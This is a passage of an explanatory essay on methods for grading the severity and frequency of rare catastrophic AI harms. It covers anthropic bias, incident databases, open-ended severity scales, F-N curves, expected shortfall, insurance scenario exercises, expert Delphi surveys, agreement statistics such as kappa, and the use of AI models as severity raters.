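The rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of disaster, but AI systems change too fast for that assumption to hold. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so ten safe years with weaker systems are little evidence of how dangerous the next one will be.

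The rule also requires knowing n. Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* points out that this number is often missing. For example, almost all of the largest American companies use software to track job applications, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI affects, so fifty reported cases of discrimination could come from a thousand decisions or a hundred million.

### Records kept by survivors

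No historical record can include human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate risks from past frequencies therefore underestimate the probability of any catastrophe that kills observers or prevents them from existing.

In a hypothetical set of 200 planets, each has a 50% chance of a certain kind of asteroid strike, and 100 are struck. Intelligent life later evolves on all 100 planets that escape but on only 10 of those struck, so only 10 of the 110 inhabited planets, or 9%, have a strike in their past. Observers who take that as the chance of a strike underestimate it by a factor of 5.5, which *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) calls the anthropic overconfidence parameter. The article also applies the idea to the impact that killed the dinosaurs, arguing that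 only a narrow range of impacts would have led to humans, so the one in our past had to fall within it.

Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that a second effect cancels this one, because survival is itself evidence that catastrophes are rare. Suppose the observers on an unharmed planet want to know whether the chance of a strike is 50% or 10%. The table shows what happens to 200 planets in each case:

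| Chance of a strike | Inhabited planets | Inhabited and never struck |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 110 | 100 (91%) |
| 10% | 182 | 180 (99%) |

The observers' clean history is as informative as it first seemed, provided they also consider how likely a planet is to be inhabited. A planet is 1.8 times as likely to end up inhabited and unharmed in the second case, where the chance is 10%, as in the first (180 planets against 100). Someone who watched from a safe distance and saw a planet escape would reach the same ratio. The history would be almost useless if the observers considered only inhabited planets, because a clean history is nearly as common among those in the first case (91%) as in the second (99%). That comparison leaves out the fact that inhabited planets are much more common in the second case.

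The disagreement is about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. One side says we learn nothing from it, because we couldn't have observed anything else. The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad example suggests otherwise. A prisoner who survives fifty marksmen could not have observed their own death, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Thomas seems to have the better argument, at least where the observers might easily never have existed.

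Other researchers look for evidence that avoids the dispute. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom use the date when Earth formed. If cosmic disasters often sterilised planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed rather late. They conclude that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* starts from the roughly 200,000 years that humans have survived. Applying the rule of three to this record gives an upper limit of about 1 in 67,000 a year on the chance of extinction, but only from natural causes such as volcanoes and asteroids. Human-made dangers are too new for the same method to give a useful limit.

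For most AI risks, the dispute makes little difference. If Case D happened, 99.9% of people would be alive to record it. The short record is a much bigger problem than survivorship bias.

### AI incident databases

AI incident databases have the usual limits of a short record. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains that they document what happened, while lists of vulnerabilities describe what could go wrong. The AI Incident Database, for instance, had 1,366 incidents in March 2026. It accepts near misses, but their severity grades reflect only the harm done, and it keeps a separate category for harms that people anticipate.

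The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* now reports 1,600 classified incidents, none of which killed a million people. By the rule of three, fewer than about 1 in 530 incidents are that deadly. If the database gained 400 incidents a year, that limit would still allow three such disasters every four years.

Weighting incidents by severity doesn't help much if the severe ones are missing from the data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applied severity weights to recorded incidents involving self-driving vehicles. About 96% were negligible or minor and only three were "substantial", so the weighted figures added little to a simple count. Incidents appeared to be getting more severe while their number levelled off, but the trend was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.078), and a single crash that killed forty people would have changed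 the result completely.

Incident records and expert opinion can differ widely, as they do on environmental harm. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, only one incident has scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. Yet the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophic environmental harm from AI above 10% over five years, even with pragmatic precautions. The tracker can't show whether the experts are too pessimistic. They may have been thinking about power and water use, which no incident report would cover because it is ongoing rather than a single event.

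Voluntary reporting adds its own bias, because people are more likely to report a dramatic deepfake than a slightly wrong insurance quote. This probably makes small harms look rarer than they are, which is the opposite of what happens to extreme ones. Alfi and Cone (2026) note in *Mapping the unknown* that nobody knows the total cost of AI incidents because nobody tracks them consistently. An assessor therefore can't correct the recorded total just by multiplying it by some factor.

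### The open-ended top level

An assessor who expects an enormous disaster may have no way to record how large it would be. The top level of the Delphi scale, for instance, covers both 1.1 million deaths and the death of all 8 billion people. Similarly, the MIT tracker's largest band for people harmed or exposed is "more than 1 million".

This hides progress as well as danger. Suppose one safety programme halves a 2% chance of 2 million deaths, and another halves a 2% chance of 8 billion. The first prevents 20,000 deaths on average and the second prevents 80 million, but both reduce the chance of a level 5 event from 2% to 1%. A third programme that reduced a threat to everyone to a threat to 2 million people would appear to achieve nothing, because both outcomes are level 5.

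The most direct remedy is to add levels. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, use six:

| Level | Deaths at which it starts | One of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | The September 11 attacks |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
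| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | A third world war |

The boundaries come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55 and so on) and rounding the results. Each level therefore covers a wider range than the one below, from a factor of 20 at the bottom to about 140 at level 5. The stated reason is that AI harms can cascade through society, but this doesn't explain why Fibonacci numbers in particular would be right.

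They pair these with likelihood levels that each cover a factor of ten. In the table, Case D scores 7 out of 9 and Case C, the hospital attack, scores 4, which avoids the reversal that an ordinary risk matrix produced. But the top score is also open-ended, so a risk with at least a 10% chance scores 9 whether it would kill 4 million people or 4 billion.

Level 6 is also open-ended, although it can only range from 500 million deaths to about 8 billion, a factor of 16. A designer could close it by reserving a seventh level for extinction. But extra levels make rating harder, because raters have to distinguish between disasters that nobody has experienced, and few people have any feeling for the difference between 50 million deaths and 500 million.

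### Curves of frequency against deaths

An F-N curve plots the yearly frequency, F, of events that kill N or more people against N, usually with both axes in powers of ten, so outcomes don't have to be sorted into levels. Safety regulators have long used these curves for dams, chemical plants and other sites where one accident could kill many people.

In the curve for cases C and D, events that kill at least one person have a frequency of 0.101 a year, which is 0.1 for the hospital attack plus 0.001 for the pathogen. The curve stays at that height up to 12 deaths, then drops to 0.001 and stays there up to 10 million. Adding up F for every value of N gives the expected number of deaths per year, about 10,001, and nearly all of it comes from the part of the curve above 12 deaths.

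Regulators can draw a limit on the same chart. The UK's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The slope of such a line determines how much weight large disasters get. If the permitted frequency falls tenfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold, one accident that kills 100 people counts the same as ten accidents that kill 10 each. The Dutch guideline for chemical plants is steeper, allowing ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years but 100 or more only once in 10 million, so a single large accident counts for more than many small ones with the same combined death toll.

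These limits apply to single sites and would give absurd results for a worldwide technology. The Dutch line, extended to 10 million deaths, would permit one such event in 10<sup>17</sup> years, which is several million times the age of the universe.

An F-N curve keeps far more information than a grade, but it requires frequency estimates. For AI, the estimates at the right-hand end of the curve would be almost entirely guesses, and a smooth line can easily make them look like measurements. The curve also covers only deaths, so Case B wouldn't appear on it. If two systems' curves cross, the chart doesn't show which system is worse.

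### Averages over the worst cases

Insurers often describe a rare loss by how often something at least as bad happens. The "1-in-100-year loss" is the amount that losses exceed in only 1% of years. This figure can miss a disaster completely, as the dosing software and the water attack show:

| Measure | People hurt in a year |
|---|---|
| Median year | 10,000 |
| Average year | 60,000 |
| 1-in-100-year loss | 10,000 |
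| Average of the worst 1% of years | About 5 million |
| 1-in-250-year loss | About 10 million |

The attack happens in 0.5% of years, so the 1-in-100-year loss excludes it and is the same as the loss in an ordinary year. The 1-in-250-year loss is a thousand times larger. The average loss over the worst 1% of years, which financial analysts call expected shortfall or conditional value at risk, includes the attack because it counts everything past the cutoff. International rules for banks' trading losses moved from a cutoff to this kind of average for much the same reason.

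A tail average still depends on how much of the tail the assessor includes. The average of the worst 10% of years is about 510,000 people, a tenth of the figure for the worst 1%. Calculating a tail average also requires a full probability distribution, and with heavy tails a single new event can change the estimate severalfold. If the Pareto exponent is 1 or less, the average is infinite no matter how little of the tail is included.

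### Scenarios and modelled losses

Some engineers grade the *worst credible* outcome instead. This stops a team from grading a chemical plant by its everyday spills, and the only probability it requires is a judgement about what is credible. But the grade depends on that judgement, so an assessor who wants a lower grade can get one by calling the worst scenario far-fetched. If "credible" means a chance of at least 1% a year, the water attack doesn't count and the grade falls from 10 million victims to ten.

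Terrorism insurance uses invented scenarios in a more disciplined way. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government created a programme that shares terrorism losses with private insurers. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes the programme's annual "data call", in which the Treasury invents one attack in detail and insurers estimate what they would have to pay. All but the smallest insurers have been required to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond.

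The scenarios are very specific. One involves a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT, a stated amount of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the southwest, so an insurer can look up which of its customers have buildings and workers in the path of the dust. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider at about the same time. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion.

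These figures suit a severity grade well because the insurers estimate the loss if the attack happens, so nobody has to agree first on how likely it is. The programme is also cheap, at $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI, with scenarios such as a financial collapse or an engineered pathogen.

*Dark Speculation* adds probabilities and gives a formula for what an assessor misses without such an exercise. If a disaster happens λ times a year and costs ξ on average, and an assessor who relies on history takes it into account with probability π, the assessor underestimates the yearly loss by

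(1 − π) × λ × ξ

For the water attack, λ is 1/200 and ξ is 10 million people. If the assessor has a 20% chance of thinking of it, the average shortfall is 0.8 × 50,000, or 40,000 people a year. However, the formula measures the shortfall against the estimates of the people who imagined the disaster, on the assumption that their errors cancel out on average. The errors won't cancel if everybody involved is too frightened. To limit this, the proposal keeps the people who write the scenarios separate from the underwriters who estimate probabilities and losses.

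A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. The chance of a particular bomb going off at a particular corner is close to zero, but that shouldn't reassure anyone about bombs in general. AI disasters could also be much larger than anything insurers normally model. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that. They estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the US about $20 trillion.

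No single method fully captures rare extreme outcomes, but an assessor can easily add one line about them to an ordinary grade. For attacks on water systems, the line could read "usually level 2; in the worst 1% of years, about 5 million people hurt; based on a modelled scenario, not on past events". A reader can then see both the typical case and the extreme one, and which of them is based on evidence.

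### Weitzman's dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

Economists have argued about how much weight to give the extreme case, mostly in connection with climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman proved what he called the dismal theorem. Under certain assumptions, the expected value of having a little more to consume in the future is infinite, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend giving up almost anything today to provide that extra consumption.

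The theorem compares how fast an extra dollar gains value as people get poorer with how fast outcomes become less likely as they get worse. Suppose that each time people's consumption falls to a tenth of its previous level, an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable. If each further fall is 1,000 times less likely than the one before, each contribution to the expected value of an extra dollar is a tenth of the previous one (100/1,000), and the total is finite. But if each further fall is only ten times less likely, each contribution is ten times the previous one (100/10), and the total is infinite.

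Weitzman argued that climate change is like the second case because scientists have limited data. They have to estimate both the average outcome and how widely outcomes vary, and uncertainty about the variation makes the tail heavier. More data would thin the tail, but nobody can collect much data about extreme warming before it happens. The same reasoning applies to a new technology with a short record.

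William Nordhaus replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*. He accepted that the shape of the tail matters but thought the theorem holds only in special conditions. It requires the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. This implies that society would pay nearly everything it has to remove a minuscule chance of ruin, and societies don't behave that way towards asteroids or any other risk. He also ran his own climate model with extreme assumptions, and catastrophe occurred only when the climate was very sensitive, the damage was very severe and governments failed to respond as the evidence came in.

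Weitzman didn't think anyone should spend an infinite amount. He accepted that an analyst can make the total finite by limiting how bad things can get, but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on the limit. The same is true of a Pareto distribution. Suppose the exponent is 0.9 and the smallest event hurts 10 people. The average event then hurts about 230 people if the analyst caps events at a million victims and about 690 if the cap is 8 billion, and no data on past events could show which cap to use.

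Nordhaus's point about governments responding in time is stronger for some AI risks than for others. If AI slowly displaces workers, governments have years to change course, but an engineered pathogen might spread to every continent within weeks. Both economists are partly right on the other points, and an assessor can use both by stating the cap and reporting how much the result changes when the cap is raised or lowered.

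### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Critics of this kind of reasoning worry that tiny probabilities of vast harm will dominate every decision. If there could be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, as Bostrom estimates, a project with a one in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction saves a million lives on average. It would therefore rank above a vaccination campaign that is certain to save 900,000. Applicants could win funding by describing a larger disaster, and nobody could show that the project's chance of preventing it is one in 100 billion rather than one in 10 billion. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward.

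*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which compares AI safety cases with those in older industries, notes that if there is even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity term in a standard risk assessment appears infinite. Severity multiplied by likelihood is then also infinite, whether the chance is one in ten or one in a trillion, so an assessor who accepts that result can't prefer the safer of two models.

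One approach is to ignore any risk with a probability below some cutoff, such as one in 100,000. But, as on a risk matrix, the result depends on how finely a company divides its risks. A thousand separate ways to cause a disaster, each with a chance just below one in 100,000, add up to a chance of almost 1%, so it is safer to apply the cutoff to the total.

Another approach is to limit how much any outcome can count. The open-ended top level does this crudely, since extinction counts no more than a million deaths. Raising the limit reduces this distortion but gives tiny probabilities more influence.

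It also helps to check how a very small probability was calculated, because the argument behind it may be wrong, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such report in a thousand contains a serious mistake, the possibility of a mistake matters far more than the reported figure. It is therefore unwise to dismiss a danger because of one reassuring calculation. It is also unwise to base a policy on a calculated chance of one in 10 billion, because no one can estimate such small probabilities accurately enough.

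However, many arguments for taking extreme AI risks seriously don't use tiny probabilities. Case D has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, or about 8% over an 80-year lifetime. The economist Charles Jones calculates that the US should spend at least 1% of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing AI risk (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). The basic reasoning doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people. US agencies typically value preventing one death at around $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

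*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has an example closer to what the critics have in mind. In one version of its economic model, the risk of extinction grows but never exceeds a level that seems almost negligible (a parameter of 0.000001). A planner who cares about everyone's welfare would still give up a substantial share of all consumption to avoid it, especially if they weigh the distant future nearly as heavily as the present. Readers who find this unreasonable can reject the weight on the future or the way the model values extinction, but the arithmetic is hard to fault.

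### Do extreme risks distract from present harms?

Other critics accept that extreme risks matter but think focusing on them takes attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster?* (2025) compares worrying about superintelligent AI before fixing today's failures to debating self-driving cars before inventing seatbelts. It objects to starting with the most speculative disasters, not to planning for disasters in general, and describes some itself, such as a trading algorithm that sets off a financial collapse.

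By contrast, an article in Lawfare argues that regulators needn't wait for precise probabilities when many experts believe the danger is substantial, even if the experts' figures are only best guesses. If a kind of disaster has never happened before, regulators would have no record of it to use until the first one occurred.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation, which worried them more to begin with. This is reassuring about public opinion, but it doesn't show what happens inside a small regulator, where inspectors who spend time on pandemics have less time for benefits software.

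A spending decision should depend less on the size of each harm than on how much of it the money would prevent. Suppose $5 million would cut dosing failures by 10%, sparing 1,000 people a year. To do as much good on average, the same money would have to lower the chance of the water attack from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 204. That may well be easier, but nobody could ever confirm it from the record, whereas a year of hospital reports would show whether dosing failures had fallen from 1,000 to 900.

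An agency that pays only for results it can count will therefore always choose the dosing software. It could instead reserve a fixed part of its budget for rare disasters. It could judge that spending by things it can observe, such as whether engineers in a surprise drill can switch the water system to manual control within an hour.

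## Collecting ratings and checking them

When a kind of disaster has never happened, assessors have to ask people how bad it would be, and the answers depend on whom they ask and how. In a sound procedure, assessors choose the raters, show them the anchors, ask them to assign a probability to each severity level, let them see one another's reasons, and measure how closely they agree.

### From choosing raters to sharing reasons

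People who build AI don't always know how it could cause harm. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would seek many of the same things, such as money and computing power. It also found that 58% were unfamiliar with another core topic, how to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. These experts may still be good judges of a biased hiring tool, but their grades for a loss of control would be less reliable. An assessor should therefore choose raters separately for each kind of harm. For Case A, the wrongly stopped benefits, a housing adviser who knows how quickly people lose their homes may be more useful than a computer scientist.

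Raters also need practice with the anchors. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 conversations that most human annotators had labelled one way and most AI models another, and found two common human errors. Annotators filed a conversation under one category when several applied, and they flagged alarming words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the definition. A severity rater could easily make the second error, for example by giving a hospital cyberattack a 4 because it sounds frightening, even though no patient missed treatment.

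The third step is to ask for a probability for each level, because a single score doesn't show how unsure a rater is. A rater may think an attack on a water company would probably be level 3 but might be level 5. If the form has room for only one number, they will probably write 3, and the possibility of a catastrophe won't be recorded. If they can spread 100 points over the levels, they might put 70 on level 3, 20 on level 4 and 10 on level 5.

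The form has to specify whether these points assume that the attack happens. If the attack has a 20% chance over five years, a 10% chance of level 5 given an attack is only a 2% chance overall. If some raters entered 10% and others 2%, the average would be meaningless. Asking raters to assume the attack happens also keeps severity separate from likelihood.

Raters then read one another's reasons and revise their answers. One rater may know that the water company can switch to manual control, while another knows that its backup pumps failed last year. Anonymity helps because junior people tend to defer to senior ones. The assessor should keep the first answers, since raters may also move towards the majority to fit in.

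### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure is the percentage of cases that two raters grade the same way, but this can be high even when they disagree about most of the cases that matter. Suppose two raters each sort 100 incidents into severe and not severe:

| | Rater 2: severe | Rater 2: not severe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: severe | 4 | 6 |
| Rater 1: not severe | 6 | 84 |

They agree on 88 incidents out of 100. But each rater calls only 10% of incidents severe, and two people who applied that label at random would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

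κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. By a common convention, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Kappa is low here because the raters agreed on only four of the 16 incidents that at least one of them called severe.

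*MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI models as mental health counsellors, reports real figures much like these. An AI model scored the severity of harm in 100 counselling dialogues, and two experts separately judged whether each dialogue was harmful. The model matched the experts' verdicts 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The comparison counted every score of 2 or more as "harmful", so it doesn't show whether the model can tell a 3 from a 4.

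For ordered levels, assessors often use a weighted kappa, which treats ratings of 3 and 4 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 4. The usual version weights each disagreement by the square of the gap, so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one. This again assumes that the steps between levels are equal.

A related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, also works when some ratings are missing. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) used it on 150 of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, and calculated it before the raters discussed their differences. This is the right order because once raters have talked until they agree, their agreement doesn't show how clear the definitions were.

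### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues followed most of these steps in their Delphi study. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

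The experts considered 24 risks in two scenarios. Under *business as usual*, governments and organisations continue what they already do and add no precautions specific to AI. Under *pragmatic mitigations*, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For each scenario, an expert spread 100 percentage points over the five severity levels to show how much harm they expected by 2030.

Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous comments explaining them. An AI-written summary appeared above the comments, and the form already contained each expert's previous answers. Both features saved time, but a summary can sway people who don't go on to read the comments, and leaving an old answer in place takes less effort than reconsidering it.

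These were the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity out of 5 | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
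| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

("Competitive dynamics" means that developers or countries race one another and release unsafe systems.)

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none of the 24 fell below 5%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%. Power centralisation was at 11%, as was inequality and unemployment. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by about 10 percentage points, as did the one for dangerous capabilities, but it started lower and ended at 7%.

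The experts also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it. They considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

### What the averages hide

The top five average severities lie within 0.05 of one another, but the highest chance of catastrophe is 1.7 times the lowest. Two invented risks show how this can happen:

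| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk P | 10% | 10% | 25% | 35% | 20% | 3.45 |
| Risk Q | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 3.45 |

Risk P is twice as likely to be catastrophic, but it is also more likely to turn out mild, so the two risks have the same average severity. Anyone who cares mainly about catastrophes should rank P first, but they can't tell that from the average. Saeri and colleagues sensibly publish the chance of a catastrophe next to it.

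That chance is an average of the experts' answers. A figure of 20% could mean that every expert said 20%, or that a fifth of them were certain of catastrophe and the rest ruled it out, in which case no expert believes the published number. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, so readers need to see the spread of answers as well as the average.

Readers also can't add up the 18 risks, because the categories overlap. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. The study didn't collect estimates of the combined chance, which could be much closer to 21.5% if the same few disasters account for most of the ratings.

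### Limits of the Delphi figures

Experts who gave the same answer may have had different harms in mind, because the anchors let a risk reach the top level through deaths, financial losses, lost rights or several other kinds of harm. One expert could give false information a 15% chance of catastrophe while thinking of $100 billion of fraud, and another could give the same figure while thinking of a worldwide collapse of democracy. The average of their answers then describes neither event. Asking experts which harm they had in mind would have separated the two groups.

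Saeri and colleagues use the 10% line only for comparison and warn that small changes to the anchors could move individual risks across it. If the panel is small, a single expert could also move a risk across the line. Suppose all 34 experts on environmental harm gave ratings and one of them put the chance of catastrophe at 80%. If that person changed their answer to zero, the average would fall from 12% to 9.6%, and only four risks would remain above 10% with mitigations.

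The panel may also be more worried than AI experts in general. Some members nominated themselves, and each rated their own specialist subjects, which people often choose because the dangers concern them. The term "pragmatic mitigations" was also deliberately vague, so one expert may have imagined a safety checklist and another an international treaty.

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. But they defined a catastrophe as around 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study required only a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. This difference in thresholds could account for the whole gap. If deaths followed a Pareto distribution, an exponent between about 0.6 and 1.15 would make the larger disasters rarer by roughly enough to explain it. The choice of raters probably matters too, since specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities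 than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

Saeri and colleagues call their results broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. That is a loose test, because an estimate of 2% would count as consistent with one of 20%.

All the experts also picked the three risks that concerned them most, and the results only partly matched the severity ranking. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and power centralisation came second, with 23.5%. Both were also near the top for severity, but overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth for concern and twentieth for severity. One explanation is that everyone could choose any risk here, including risks they knew only from the news. Another is that people worry about harms that the severity scale barely covers, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The results fit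 both explanations, but only the second is a reason to change the scale.

### AI models as raters

Asking 272 experts to grade every new AI incident would be impractical, so the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses an AI model. In the version Mylius described in 2025, the model first summarised the reports of an incident and listed the harms. In a second request, it rated the severity of each harm from that list alone, because the commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. An error of two points is serious on scales like these, and on the Delphi scale it can be the difference between injuries and a hundred deaths.

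The tracker's website now states that the model's ratings match an expert consensus about as closely as two independent experts' ratings match each other. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot test of this. Two reviewers separately rated ten incidents for ten kinds of harm, then discussed their differences and settled on a consensus. Eight AI models rated the same incidents, and several matched the consensus at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other.

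This is a low bar, because the two reviewers' weighted kappa for severity was only 0.31. The comparison also favours the models, because they were scored against labels that two people had already corrected, while each reviewer was scored against the other's uncorrected first attempt. The tracker now covers 13 kinds of harm, so the pilot can't show how well a model rates the three newer ones, which include the psychological harm in Case B.

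MIT also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Averaged over all five classification tasks in the pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time. Consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the answers are correct, because a model can misread an anchor the same way every time.

An AI model can agree well with human raters overall but much less on one part of the task. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* tested a model on a simpler task, deciding whether an incident fits a question such as "how many self-driving cars injured someone or damaged property?" The model's average kappa with the human raters was 0.69, compared with 0.56 among the humans. But on whether the right kind of harm had occurred, the model scored 0.51 and the humans 0.80.

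Even perfect ratings wouldn't make the tracker representative, because its incidents would still come from voluntary reports.

### Five AI judges with separate scores

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) used AI ratings to compare policies. An AI model read a short story about a harm, such as political manipulation through AI-written news, and rewrote it as if certain laws were in force. The model then rated both versions. The laws counted as helpful if the rewritten version scored lower.

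The model played a panel of five judges, including a venture capitalist, a worried parent and a professor of communication. Each judge gave separate scores from 1 to 5 for severity (how bad the harm would be), magnitude (how many people it would affect) and plausibility. The team then combined the reductions in severity and magnitude, with weights of 0.65 and 0.35. Because the scores are separate, a reader who prefers other weights can recalculate the result. However, the instructions introduce magnitude as "breadth, scale, and persistence", so a judge might raise the magnitude score for a long-lasting harm that affects few people.

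The team wanted the model's scores to match those of ordinary people, but people hardly agreed with one another. Six or seven people had rated each of 234 stories, and the reliability of their ratings averaged 0.07. So the team had 109 people rate 18 stories, with about 36 ratings for each, and compared the model's scores with the average ratings. The correlation was 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for magnitude and 0.62 for plausibility.

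A model can match the average well even when individuals disagree, because much of their disagreement cancels out. If any two raters' scores have a correlation of r, the reliability of an average over k raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

When r is 0.07, this comes to 0.31 for six raters and 0.73 for 36. An assessor with only two or three raters per case should therefore put little weight on their average when individual agreement is this low.

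A judge who scores every story exactly one point lower than the other judges still correlates perfectly with them, which is a serious weakness when correlation is used to check severity grades. Barnett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried two Claude models, which gave consistently lower scores than the OpenAI model they had chosen. The changes in score between the two versions of a story didn't differ significantly, so the choice of model made little difference to comparisons between policies. But if a score of 4 triggered a legal duty, the choice of model could determine whether the duty applied.

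One model also writes all five judges' scores in a single answer, so the scores aren't independent. Agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

### Insensitivity to the number of victims

People's reactions to a harm grow much more slowly than the number of victims, an effect psychologists call scope insensitivity. Desvousges and colleagues (1992) asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

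*Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), a paper on data visualisation, reviews research on psychic numbing, the weakening of empathy as the number of victims grows. People generally show little difference in empathy between one very large death toll and another. One suggested remedy is to leave out the full scale of a tragedy. That may help a charity raise money, but a severity rater needs to know the scale.

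Percentages can also mislead raters. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that people valued saving 4,500 lives more highly in a refugee camp of 11,000 than in one of 250,000.

AI raters may have a similar problem. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked AI models to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. When nine models rated each amount in isolation, each model's ratings grew roughly as the amount raised to a power between 0.01 and 0.37, so each extra pound added less than the one before. At a power of 0.37, a loss 60 times as large gets a rating about 4.5 times as strong, while at 0.01 the rating is only 4% stronger. The study used small sums of money rather than deaths, so it is only weak evidence about severity ratings.

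A flattening curve is sometimes correct. If each severity level covers a factor of 100, a hundred times as many victims should raise the grade by only one level. Raters make an error when they give 100,000 deaths and 10 million deaths the same grade even though the anchors put them on different levels. An assessor can mostly prevent this by asking raters to estimate the number of victims and then looking up the level, instead of asking how bad the event seems.

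### Differences between lay people and experts

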